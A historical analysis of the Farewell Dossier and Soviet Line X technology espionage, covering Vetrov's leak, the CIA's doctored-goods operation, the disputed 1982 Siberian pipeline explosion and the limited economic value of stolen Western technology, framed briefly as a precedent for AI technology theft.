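# The Farewell Dossier and Soviet Line X espionage as precedent for AI technology theft

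## The Soviet collection system and the officer who exposed it

The Farewell Dossier is a set of several thousand KGB documents on the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell, passed them to French counter-intelligence in 1981 and 1982. People who worry about smuggled AI chips and stolen model weights (the numbers an AI model learns in training) cite the case because the documents show how a state that had fallen behind in computing organised the theft of technology it lacked.

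The programme expanded under détente, the easing of relations that President Nixon and Henry Kissinger pursued with Moscow in the early 1970s. The Soviet leadership wanted grain, credit and technology from it. Gus Weiss, who handled technology transfer on the US National Security Council staff, recalls in *Duping the Soviets* that Soviet science was strong but managers struggled to turn laboratory results into products, and that the country trailed the West by more than a decade in computers and microelectronics. Trade could close only part of that gap because CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed which goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, allowed sales above its limits only by special exception.

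In late 1973 Nixon ordered a study of which computers the United States could prudently sell, and Weiss ran it. According to the study, the Soviets were short of foreign currency and would therefore spend what they had on the most powerful machines, which were used for nuclear weapons calculations and cryptography. American firms stood to earn little, and the security risk was large. On 14 March 1974 Nixon accepted the recommendations in National Security Decision Memorandum 247 (NSDM 247), which moderately raised the power limit on the computers firms could sell, restricted sales of the technology for making them, and barred sales of the largest computers.

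Moscow had already rebuilt its espionage effort in 1970, before NSDM 247 closed the legal route to powerful computers. Without that route, Soviet engineers had to design their own computers with whatever the collectors could bring them.

The rebuilt effort centred on Directorate T, the science and technology branch of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. Its officers abroad were known as Line X. Some accounts date the directorate's founding to 1963 and others to 1970. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) explains that the KGB set up a Tenth Department for the work in 1963 and upgraded it to Directorate T in 1970.

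### One order, from request to report

The fullest public description of the system is *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. The US government published it to win support for tighter controls, and it does not name Vetrov. But it reproduces entries from Soviet order lists, and one of them can be traced through nearly the whole collection process.

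In the early 1980s the Soviet Ministry of the Electronics Industry wanted an American machine for testing semiconductor memory, a Fairchild/Xincom model. It sent a request to the Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, a small body of the top executives of the main defence ministries. The VPK turned requests from design bureaus in twelve industries into formal orders, which it called requirements. Each order described the item, ranked its priority, set a spending limit and assigned a collector. Most also named the firms that had the item, and sometimes individual people. For the memory tester, the VPK ordered a sample and its documentation, and assigned the collection jointly to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB.

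After the collectors obtained the tester, Soviet engineers copied its design concepts into their own machine and, according to the white paper, saved several hundred man-years of development. Such figures came from the last stage of the cycle. Directorate T evaluated what Line X sent home, while the State Committee for Science and Technology processed material for the whole programme and checked that industry was absorbing it. Each ministry then assessed what it had gained. The VPK combined these assessments in an annual report, with counts of documents and samples, orders met and roubles saved. It sent the report to the leaders of the government and the Communist Party, with copies to the collecting agencies. The Office of the Secretary of Defense conceded that managers had a reason to exaggerate the savings, because a large figure made them look useful.

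Each year the VPK set aside about half a billion roubles for these purchases, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power, and issued 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed orders. Selected research papers on American missile defence could cost more than 200,000 roubles, or $560,000.

Line X was one of several collectors. Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Military intelligence, the GRU, had some 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology as part of their duties. For some customers the GRU did far better than the KGB, probably meeting ten times as many orders for the communications equipment industry and five times as many for the makers of strategic missiles. The East European services also collected technology, often in return for Soviet economic concessions, and Western firms saw Poles and Hungarians as less of a threat. Together the KGB,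 the GRU and these allied services met 60 to 70 percent of the orders that were fully satisfied, and about 90 percent of those that Soviet users ranked as most significant.

### How the collectors worked

Much of the collecting was legal. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified. Collectors searched NASA reports and public databases, and the VPK picked out at least 35 scientific conferences in advance as likely sources of information on particular military problems.

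Visiting delegations fell somewhere between legal and illegal collection. Joint US–Soviet commissions, a product of détente, brought Soviet specialists to American firms and laboratories from 1972. Weiss writes that about a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary. The request broke no rule, but it left the Defense Department no time to object.

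Recruited employees supplied information that visitors could not get. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. By the white paper's estimate, his material advanced Soviet radar technology by about five years. James Harper, an electronics engineer in California, got access to missile defence contracts through his girlfriend, whom he later married, and also sold to the Poles. Manfred Rotsch, who headed the planning department of the West German aircraft maker Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, spied for the KGB from 1967 to 1984. A subtler method was to use "acceptance engineers", quality inspectors whom Moscow posted for a year or more to Western factories filling Soviet contracts. They could study production methods and look for possible recruits while doing a legitimate job.

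Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer in Tokyo in the late 1970s, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an engineer might take $100,000 for something that had cost $5 million (*How the Secrets Moved East*, 1997). He recalled that the 25 Line X officers in Japan shipped a ton of samples and documents to Moscow every two weeks.

Front companies mostly served a separate programme. The VPK wanted single items to study and copy, but factories also wanted equipment in bulk for their production lines. To get it, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services used professional smugglers, whom the white paper calls diverters. A diverter signed his contract in Moscow, set up his own shell companies, arranged purchase and shipping, and collected payment by letter of credit, so the Soviets ran almost no risk if customs officers caught him. One diverter, the West German Richard Mueller, at one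 time had more than 75 firms in six countries. In late 1983 he tried to move seven large American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through shell companies in South Africa and West Germany, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment. In the 1970s, American officials had intercepted an embargoed computer that a Line X dummy corporation had bought and, Weiss reports, sent the container on full of sandbags, with a note.

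### Vetrov

Vetrov was an engineer whom the KGB posted to Paris from 1965 to 1970 to obtain technology. He cultivated Jacques Prévost, among others, a senior employee of the electronics firm Thomson-CSF who was in touch with the DST, the French domestic counter-intelligence service. In the summer of 1970 Vetrov crashed his car while drunk, and Prévost had it repaired before Vetrov's superiors found out. The two became real friends, according to *L'affaire Farewell selon le Colonel Patrick Ferrand* (2021), which AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans, published under the name of Vetrov's later handler in Moscow. The French approached Vetrov at the time, without success.

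Vetrov's posting to Canada ended early over misconduct, and he returned to a desk job in Directorate T. There he evaluated what Line X collected and prepared files for the senior officials who approved new operations. An officer in that job had little hope of another posting abroad. He wrote a report on how to improve the system, but his superiors ignored it.

Vetrov's motives are still in dispute. Weiss calls them ideological, while Oleson suggests frustration with Soviet life and perhaps a grudge about promotion. Ferrand quotes, but disagrees with, the Russian journalist Sergei Kostin, who found nothing in Vetrov's conduct to suggest that he was secretly fighting communism. Vetrov asked for neither money nor a new life in the West, so greed is an unlikely explanation, but the others remain possible.

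Vetrov contacted Prévost in 1980 by Oleson's account, or in 1981 by the French ones, and the deliveries began in the spring of 1981. The DST was an odd choice of service. CF2R's *La véritable portée de l'affaire Farewell* (2009) points out that it was a police body and was not supposed to run agents abroad. It should have handed the case to the foreign intelligence service, the SDECE, but the KGB watched the SDECE's Moscow station closely, and Vetrov believed that the KGB had an agent inside the service. So the DST improvised, using Thomson-CSF's representative in Moscow to take the first deliveries. A French military attaché and his wife then took over, and Vetrov and the wife exchanged shopping baskets in a Moscow market.

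Accounts differ on how much the CIA helped. Oleson, drawing on an unpublished paper by David Major, writes that the agency supplied a pen with a hidden camera and watched for KGB surveillance in Moscow. Ferrand agrees that the Americans provided the camera technology and that at first only they could develop the film, but he denies that they took any part in the Moscow operation. He was there, so his account deserves more weight on that point. The DST feared for a long time that the operation was a Soviet deception. KGB veterans later told Western counterparts that they had never suspected Vetrov and that the French had run him like amateurs.

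In July 1981, at the Ottawa economic summit, President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in a private meeting and offered to share the material. Mitterrand had just brought Communist ministers into his government, which alarmed Washington, and the offer did much to restore trust. He later came to believe that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether he would pass the papers on. Weiss, who saw the case from the American side, says Mitterrand was mistaken.

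Vetrov stopped coming to meetings after February 1982. He had stabbed his mistress, who survived, and killed a man who came upon them. Weiss identifies the dead man as a KGB colleague, the official Soviet account as a militiaman, and Air & Space Forces Magazine as a passer-by. The stabbing probably happened in early 1982, when Weiss dates it and Vetrov began missing meetings with his handler, although the magazine dates it to November. A Soviet court treated the case as an ordinary crime and sent Vetrov to prison in Irkutsk, for 12 years according to Ferrand and 15 according to the magazine. The DST learned of the arrest only in autumn 1982, from the Americans. The KGB discovered his treason in April 1983 according to Ferrand, after France had expelled a group of Soviet officials, and in autumn 1983 according to the magazine.

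Weiss and CF2R date the execution to 1983, and the magazine says "most likely in late 1983". Riehle (2023), in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*, gives 1985. The later date has better support, because the French defence library's catalogue gives Vetrov's dates as 1932–1985 in its entry for Nart and Debain's *L'affaire Farewell* (2013), an insider history whose first author ran the case at the DST. Weiss is also unreliable on Vetrov's biography, since he gives his age in 1981 as 53, when a man born in 1932 was 49 at most.

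### What the papers held

Estimates of the number of documents range from nearly 3,000 to 4,000, though some writers give the figure as 4,000 pages. Ferrand says about 70 percent of the information concerned the United States.

Counts of the Soviet officers whom Vetrov identified vary. Weiss gives more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations, Oleson 250, and CF2R more than 400 members of the Soviet services. Ferrand's figure is 222 Line X officers under diplomatic cover, plus 70 clandestine agents of Directorate T. It is the most exact, comes from the man who handled Vetrov, and is consistent with Weiss's. Vetrov did not know the names of the Westerners spying for Line X and could only help to describe them, which is presumably why Weiss writes of more than 100 "leads" to recruits.

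The rest of the material identified the Soviet organisations involved and included Directorate T's summaries of what it had sought, what it had obtained and what it still lacked. From these summaries, Weiss concluded that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its collection orders. A white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense put the share at about one-third a year. The two figures probably measure different things, because Weiss was describing Line X's record since 1970, while the white paper covered all collectors in a single year, with unmet orders carried over to the next. The lower figure is safer for the programme as a whole because the white paper states what it counted.

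The KGB normally kept its departments separate, and some professionals doubted that one man could have known so much. Ferrand answers that files from across those departments reached Vetrov's desk. Top-secret files stayed in his office for a few days, while he shared them with his handler, before being returned to their safes. A case officer in Paris could have betrayed his colleagues and his own agents, but Vetrov could show which Western products Soviet designers had already copied, which firms the VPK meant to try next, and which problems Soviet industry could not solve unaided. A list of spies loses its value once Moscow replaces them. The unmet orders showed where Soviet industry was weak, and the CIA later used them to choose which doctored goods to plant.

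CF2R is less impressed by Vetrov's disclosures. It argues that the West had known the aims of Soviet technical espionage since 1961, when Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, revealed them, and that Vetrov added useful detail. That may be true of the aims, but it does not fit Weiss's memory of Washington in the 1970s, where he and a few colleagues warned of an organised effort and were told there was no evidence, no sources and no interest. Weiss had his own warnings to vindicate, but Ferrand makes a similar point from the French side, saying that the planning behind the theft surprised Western governments more than the amount.

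### The expulsions

In April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials and published their names. It also gave its allies the identities of Line X officers, and over the following weeks nine more countries, including West Germany, Japan and the United States, expelled Soviet officers. Riehle knows of no other time in the Cold War when countries expelled Soviet officials in sympathy with another country. Several governments tried to protect Vetrov by hinting that their information came from the defector Vladimir Kuzichkin. If Ferrand has the date right, the ruse failed and the expulsions led the KGB to Vetrov.

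The total number of expulsions is harder to establish than the 47 from France. Riehle says other countries expelled nearly 150 and cites Weiss's article, but Weiss wrote that the West expelled or compromised about 200 officers "and their sources", which is a wider category. The white paper counts 141 Soviets expelled from 25 countries in all of 1983. Riehle counts over 200 from 26 countries that year, including large groups from Iran, Bangladesh and Grenada that had nothing to do with stolen technology. Some governments expelled officers quietly, so the public counts may be low. Even so, 200 looks too high for the number of Farewell expulsions.

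Weiss writes that Line X collapsed in Europe and "would not recover". Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's last effective head, acknowledged that Vetrov's treason had put his service in difficulty, according to AASSDN's *Quelles conséquences géopolitiques de l'affaire Farewell ?* (2021), a report on a Paris conference about the case. But Weiss grants that some GRU officers escaped exposure. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense still expected the VPK's collectors to meet more than 5,000 orders over the five years ending that year, compared with 3,500 in the previous five.

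The evidence better supports Riehle's judgement that the damage was severe but temporary. Moscow sent new officers, whom Western services had to identify from scratch, and gave some of the expelled ones jobs in East Berlin, from where they could travel into West Germany. Two KGB technology officers who defected in 1991, Sergei Illarionov in Italy and Vladimir Konoplev in Belgium, revealed that the KGB had rebuilt the network. The officers Belgium expelled on Konoplev's information included the handlers of an agent the KGB had recruited as early as 1967.

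## The doctored goods and the disputed pipeline explosion

The CIA received Vetrov's papers in August 1981 and struggled for months to decide what to do with them. The usual response was to expel the Line X officers. Gus Weiss read the papers that autumn and proposed an alternative to CIA director William Casey in January 1982.

Under his plan, the CIA would pick items from the unmet orders in Directorate T's summaries and get manufacturers to alter them so that they worked on arrival and failed later. It would then leave the goods where Line X could acquire them through its usual channels. Soviet factories and weapons makers would install them and discover the faults only in use.

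Casey liked the plan, and President Reagan approved it. According to Weiss, the FBI handled the work inside the United States and the CIA handled it abroad. The CIA team also studied export licence applications, presumably to see which firms Soviet buyers were approaching. Casey told very few people. Oleson writes that Casey briefed the secretaries of state, defence and commerce and the head of the FBI, but not Congress or Reagan's chief of staff, James Baker, since an opponent could have stopped the plan by leaking it.

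Oleson takes one example from the historian Derek Leebaert, in which the president of Texas Instruments agreed to let Soviet collectors intercept one of the company's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam. The machine had been altered, but it worked properly for a few months, long enough for its new owners to trust it.

### Could the plan succeed even if the Soviets discovered it?

Weiss told Casey that the operation would "succeed even if compromised", because if a double agent warned the KGB, the Soviets would probably question and reject everything Line X had collected.

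This argument is partly right. A buyer who knows that some goods are bad, but not which ones, has to test them all or do without. But the Soviets would have had reason to reject everything only if doctored goods were common, or if one failure could do more harm than all the sound goods were worth. Most of the documents reaching Moscow were unclassified, and the CIA could not alter published Western science. Line X had also been collecting for more than a decade before the plan began. A sensible ministry would have tested whatever went into critical systems and kept using the rest. A well-placed informant could also have told the KGB which items to avoid. If the Soviets had discovered the plan, they would have lost time and money, though probably less than Weiss expected.

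The evidence of what the doctored goods did is poor. William Safire, a newspaper columnist who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, wrote in a column reprinted by Taipei Times (2004) that suspicion of stolen software stopped or delayed the work of thousands of technicians, but he gave no source. Oleson reports that the Soviet minister for science and technology concluded that someone had sabotaged the technology, and that the defence minister wondered whether the KGB had supplied bad equipment to the troops in Afghanistan. Both stories come from a video documentary. In 1985 the Pentagon still expected the number of satisfied Soviet orders to rise, which does not suggest that industry had stopped trusting the collectors.

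Weiss wrote in 1996 that the programme "was never detected". If he was right, the Soviets never had reason for the general distrust he had predicted. But Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004) reports that Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff, says the Soviets found out in 1985. That was the year the CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the KGB. Oleson writes that Ames warned the KGB that the Americans might be feeding it false data on the space shuttle, and that Robert Hanssen, a Soviet spy in the FBI, identified Weiss. Those details come from the same documentary, so they need caution. By 1986 the American press had reported part of the deception, and Moscow could have read about it there. Weiss's claim may hold for the first two or three years.

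### What the method needed

The CIA needed a current list of the technology the Soviets wanted. Vetrov had supplied one, but his deliveries ended about a month after Weiss met Casey. The VPK revised its orders every year, so the list became less accurate the longer the operation ran.

The CIA also had to reach the collectors. It knew the names of many Line X officers and could offer them goods through double agents or cooperative firms. But the GRU and the East European services had their own suppliers, and Weiss hoped to control only part of what Line X itself collected.

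The plan depended on the Soviets being unable to test everything properly. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times in 2004 that the service thoroughly checked its secret purchases. Checks on delivery would catch crude tampering but not a chip designed to fail months later. Soviet habits also made faults hard to trace. Oleson writes that when a factory broke down, the authorities blamed its manager, and the KGB answered complaints by insisting that the goods were the best in the West.

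Manufacturers had to help because they knew their products well enough to hide a fault in them. Weiss says that American companies did so.

The planners also had to accept harm to bystanders. A flaw in the design of a chemical plant could kill its workers, and nobody in Washington could control where a stolen component ended up. Matt Bivens (2004), in *Farewell Dossier: Wrong in a Big Way*, objected that the people celebrating the supposed pipeline explosion did not seem to care whether it had killed no one or thousands. Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, added that the Soviets might have mistaken such a blast for a nuclear attack, or set off an explosion in Oklahoma or Louisiana in response. The objection applies to the method whether or not the pipeline explosion happened. Reed argued in defence that the United States tampered only with technology the Soviets stole, not with technology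 it sold, but workers in the plant would be in danger either way.

The CIA later used the same method against another secret buyer. According to an account that Oleson quotes, in about 2000 the agency infiltrated the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology, and slipped doctored parts into shipments for Iran and Libya.

### The goods and the evidence for them

The doctored goods have been described many times, but for most of the items, every account traces back to Weiss. Reed was not directly involved in the operation, and the account in his memoir, *At the Abyss* (2004), draws on Weiss's unpublished notes. Safire relied on Reed, and Oleson cites Weiss, Reed, and Safire.

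False technical data is the main exception. In 1986 Aviation Week reported that the Pentagon had been misstating the performance of several projects for more than two years. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* lists high-speed microchips, stealth aircraft and perhaps the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield, and says the figures also deceived Congress and the American public. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* reports that four unnamed former officials told the New York Times in 1993 about a programme to feed Moscow "half-truths and lies" about SDI. Weiss may have been one of the four, but at least three were other people.

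Some Soviet testimony supports the claim that hardware was altered. Lieutenant General Nikolai Brusnitsin, the deputy chairman of the State Technical Commission, wrote a short book about devices that Soviet intelligence had found in imported equipment. Some tracked where a machine went, some relayed data, and some destroyed a computer's software and memory. His most drastic example was a virus in a computer that a West German firm had sold to a Soviet shoe factory. The political scientist Thomas Rid describes the book in a passage reproduced in *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982* (2019), a question-and-answer page begun by the user dont_shog_me_bro. A shoe factory seems an odd target for Weiss's plan, and someone else may have been responsible, but if Brusnitsin is right, somebody was sabotaging computers bound for the Soviet Union.

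| Reported item | Who reports it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False data on stealth aircraft and space defence | Weiss, Time, Los Angeles Times | Good: press reports from 1986 and 1993 support Weiss |
| Misleading information on tactical aircraft | Weiss, Nextgov | Fair: only Weiss, but similar to the better-supported data |
| Computer chips that passed tests and failed in use | Weiss, Nextgov | Fair: only Weiss, though Brusnitsin makes it more believable |
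| Chip-testing machine intercepted in Rotterdam | Oleson | Fair: Leebaert names the firm and the port, but there is no Soviet confirmation |
| Flawed turbines on a gas pipeline | Weiss | Weak: only Weiss, who gives no place or date |
| Defective plans for chemical plants and a tractor factory | Weiss | Weak, for the same reason |
| A space shuttle design that NASA had rejected | Weiss, Oleson | Weak as an example of sabotage |

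The Soviet shuttle, Buran, flew on 15 November 1988, orbiting the Earth twice without a crew and landing itself on a runway. It never flew again, and the programme later ran out of money. Oleson lists the shuttle among the doctored goods and wrongly says it never flew. Weiss wrote only that it was a rejected NASA design, apparently on the word of James Fletcher, the head of NASA. NASA could have rejected a design for its cost or its payload, so even if the Soviets did copy one, it need not have been defective. At most the Americans encouraged Moscow to spend heavily on something it did not need.

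### Reed's account of the explosion

According to Reed, the Soviets wanted software to run the valves, compressors and storage sites of a new pipeline from the Urengoi gas field in Siberia to Western Europe. After American suppliers refused to sell it, the KGB sent an operative into a Canadian software company. Vetrov's papers had alerted the CIA, which worked with the Canadians to add a Trojan horse (hidden instructions in a program that otherwise works) to the software.

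Reed told Wired in 2004 that the software ran well for four or five months and then triggered a test at pressures far beyond what the pipeline could bear. The planners expected leaks "all the way from Siberia to Germany", but the welds blew apart. American infrared satellites detected the fire, and the Air Force's chief of intelligence rated it as equal to 3,000 tons of TNT. The North American air defence command feared a missile launch. Satellites built to detect nuclear explosions recorded no electromagnetic pulse. Weiss then told his colleagues not to worry, but he didn't tell Reed why until 20 years later.

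Weiss died in November 2003, a few months before the memoir appeared, so reporters could not ask him about it. His 1996 article in a CIA journal mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no software and no explosion. He may have had to leave them out, because The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* describes the pipeline sabotage as a closely guarded secret. But secrecy did not stop him from mentioning the turbines or boasting of the programme's "great success". Flawed turbines are also poor support for Reed's version, because turbines drive the compressors, and a breakdown would normally lower the pressure in the pipe.

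The dates are a problem too. Reagan approved the plan in January 1982, and Reed writes that shipments began within a few months. If the software ran for four or five months before the explosion, the explosion could hardly have come before late summer, even if Soviet engineers installed the program the day it arrived. Safire puts the explosion in June, and Reed told reporters that it was in the summer. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* puts it around Halloween, the only one of the three dates that comfortably fits this timeline.

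The pipeline Reed describes was not yet running on any of those dates. RFE/RL wrote in 2006 that the Soviet Union was only beginning to build the export line from Urengoi in 1982. *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*, a blog essay very hostile to American policy, reports that workers had laid all the pipe by July 1983 and then began installing 40 compressors, and that the first gas reached Europe in January 1984. In 1982, then, the line had no gas and no compressors for a Trojan horse to drive too fast. Reed also says the pipeline crossed Kazakhstan, but it did not.

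RFE/RL avoids this difficulty by assuming that the CIA attacked a second, unidentified pipeline. Older lines did carry gas in 1982, but they probably lacked the computers that the sabotage required. V. D. Zakhmatov and two co-authors published the recollections of an engineer who spent about 250 days a year from 1980 to 1982 repairing gas pipelines between Ufa and Tyumen. He said that operators then ran the pipelines mostly by hand and that computer control came only in the late 1990s. Relief valves along the route also released excess pressure regardless of the main controls. He had worked on the major accidents of those years and had never heard of this one. He is not a neutral witness, since he also denied that Soviet industry simply copied Western technology, which the VPK's own records contradict. But if his account of the equipment is right, the explosion Reed describes would have required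 either a new pipeline that was not yet operating or an old one that had little software to sabotage.

At least one gas pipeline exploded in Siberia in 1982. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the Tyumen region that year, told The Moscow Times that it blew up in April about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk. A government commission blamed the builders for leaving out a bend that would have let the pipe expand and weights that would have held it down in the marsh. The pipe rose out of the ground on a warm day, then shrank in the cold night and snapped. The fire spread to a parallel line 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt, but Chelyabinsk had no gas for a day. The damaged lines were not part of the export route, and Pchelintsev knew of no other gas explosion in his region that year.

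Oleson repeats another version, from an unnamed source, in which an engineer kept raising the pressure in a leaking pipeline until a passing train ignited the gas. This closely resembles the disaster near Ufa in June 1989, when two trains ignited leaking gas and hundreds of people died. Someone may have confused the two events.

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Rid called the evidence "so thin and questionable" that the explosion could not count as a proven case of sabotage by software. He pointed out that the press reported other Soviet pipeline accidents in the early 1980s but not this one, and that the CIA had never confirmed it. According to a review in Inside Story, he added in a later book of the same name that sabotage code would have been very hard to hide in the simple software of 1982. This point is weaker than the others because it depends on how closely Soviet engineers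 could inspect a program they had stolen.

### The case for Reed, and a verdict

Reed answered some of these objections. He told Wired that the CIA had vetted the details and approved them for publication, and that several former senior officials had vouched for Weiss. He also said that nobody should look to the KGB for facts or trust a Soviet government commission. His distrust of the KGB had some basis, since Pchelintsev's service would have been badly embarrassed if it had stolen the software that caused the explosion.

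The Tobolsk accident also helps Reed's case in one respect, because it weakens Rid's argument from the lack of press reports. According to The Moscow Times, nobody disclosed the accident until Reed's book came out, so a large pipeline explosion could stay out of the news for 22 years. Even the three-kiloton figure is possible if it referred to heat, which infrared satellites detect. By a rough calculation, the gas in a few kilometres of a large pipeline holds about that much energy.

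CIA clearance shows only that the reviewers were willing to let Reed publish, and a colleague's good reputation does not confirm an explosion. The lack of documents is harder to explain. Reed says the planners wrote no memoranda about the project, which would explain why no order for the sabotage has turned up, but not why there is no record from the satellite operators, the air defence command or Air Force intelligence. Their staff knew nothing of the plan and would have logged the event. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, had found no American government records of the explosion when it published its account, and relied largely on Reed.

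Reed himself later became less sure. In October 2010 he told the journalist Kim Zetter, "I don't really know if it happened." According to Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), as quoted on dont_shog_me_bro's page, he still remembered an event that had puzzled the intelligence agencies and had no doubt about the wider campaign to alter technology bound for the Soviet Union.

There is good evidence that the United States fed false data to Soviet collectors, and it probably planted some doctored hardware as well, though nobody has shown how much damage that did. The pipeline story, however, is very probably false. A satellite log, a Soviet accident report or the records of the Canadian company, which Reed does not name, could still make it credible. Without such evidence, the most likely explanation is that Reed remembered the alarm over the Tobolsk fire, which came three months after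 he joined the National Security Council staff, and that he or Weiss later connected it with the doctored goods. The fire came too early for the software to have caused it.

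## What stolen technology gave the Soviet Union, and what tighter export controls changed

Most of what Soviet collectors sent home was genuine, since the CIA could doctor only a small part of it. It is hard to tell how much it helped because nobody could observe how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without the theft. Soviet engineers also made progress of their own in those years and bought Western equipment legally, so theft did not account for all the catching up. Even if the technology gap with the West had stayed constant, theft might have kept it from widening.

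### What the Soviet records counted

The best figures come from Soviet records that the Office of the Secretary of Defense used for its 1985 white paper. They show that Western hardware and documents helped more than 5,000 military research projects a year in the early 1980s, up from more than 4,000 in the late 1970s. That was virtually every military research project in the country, which suggests that ministries counted projects that had benefited only slightly. In most of these projects, the material only raised the technical level. More than a thousand a year skipped or shortened a stage of research, several hundred were new projects that the material had prompted, and about a hundred changed their technical approach. Military research projects used about half the hardware and a fifth of the documents.

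The ministries also reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. This was mostly the cost of the scientists who would otherwise have done the work, so the figure depended on each ministry's guess about how long its own institutes would have needed. A high guess helped the ministry justify its orders. The Office of the Secretary of Defense allowed for such exaggeration but still thought the total was conservative, partly because it left out capital costs. The total could therefore be too high or too low.

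Even at face value, the savings look small beside the VPK's purchasing fund, which came to some 2.5 billion roubles over the same five years. The collectors may not have spent it all, but the programme may well have cost more than it saved in research.

Soviet leaders presumably cared more about time and quality. According to the white paper, Western technology cut up to two years from well-advanced research projects and up to five from those at an early stage. But the basic time the Soviets needed to field a new weapon stayed about the same, so the main gain was better weapons.

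### Four to six years behind, or fifteen?

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. It attributed most of this to Western production equipment, of which the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces, but did not explain how it had measured the lead. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who campaigned for tighter controls, told Congress that the lead had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1960s to 3–5, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984). With Perle's earlier starting point, the Soviets were catching up roughly half as fast.

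Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, gave a far larger figure in 1994. According to Weiss, Sagdeev wrote that the Soviets had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret study from the same year as the white paper, helps reconcile these estimates. It compared when each country first delivered an equivalent civilian product.

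| Product | Soviet lag at first delivery |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframe computers | 7–8 years |
| Magnetic disk systems | about 10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years, with no Soviet machine yet |

The Pentagon's estimate of a 4–6 year lag matches the figure for microprocessors. But the CIA warned that the lag would be several years longer if quantity and quality were counted, and about four years longer for mainframes. Manufacturers in the non-Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller. Chan (2015) cites an estimate that the United States had about 1.3 million mainframes and minicomputers in 1986, compared with 10,000 in the Soviet Union, and puts the Soviet lag in computing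 at 20 years by the end of the decade.

Both estimates can be right, because a Soviet plant could produce its first copy of an American chip about five years late while most of the country waited much longer for working computers. The estimates also date from different years, and the CIA expected the Soviets to fall further behind during the rest of the 1980s. The five-year figure is more relevant to military projects, since a missile programme needs few chips and the CIA believed that the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military work. Sagdeev's 15 years is the better guide to the wider economy.

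Neither figure measures the effect of theft alone. Some of the production equipment was not under export control, and until 1980 the Soviets could legally buy hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material of chips.

### Why copying did not close the gap

The economist Philip Hanson and the historian Chris Miller both argue that the Soviet Union had too little absorptive capacity, the ability to understand, reproduce, spread and improve technology obtained from outside. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw on both in *Hard Then, Harder Now* and conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than Western controls did.

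Miller's main argument is that by the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production line and equipped a plant, Western firms had moved on. The mainframes fit this well. Soviet copies of IBM's System/360 appeared seven to eight years after the originals, and copies of its successor, the System/370, were just as late. Copying IBM spared the Soviets much of the cost of design and let them use IBM's software, but it left them about as far behind as before.

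Chips were also becoming harder to copy. Soviet engineers had reproduced Intel's 8080A microprocessor with small changes and kept the American part number. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected them to struggle with newer chips, because they would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master a more complex production process.

The Soviet Union struggled even when it bought a whole factory. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on wires. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memory the same year.

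In an interview for Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, Miller also points to the lack of a large civilian market. Chipmakers need high sales to pay for research, and the Soviet industry sold mainly to the military. Low output also slowed learning. American manufacturers said, either to CIA analysts or publicly, that they quickly found the steps that ruined chips because their production runs were so large.

 

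Soviet managers had little reason to experiment, because new equipment could disrupt production and make them miss their quotas. Their organisations also competed for the same goods. According to Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all want the same IBM computer. The leadership knew it had a problem, and *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a report on Soviet technology policy, describes five attempts at reform, including corporations that combined research and development.

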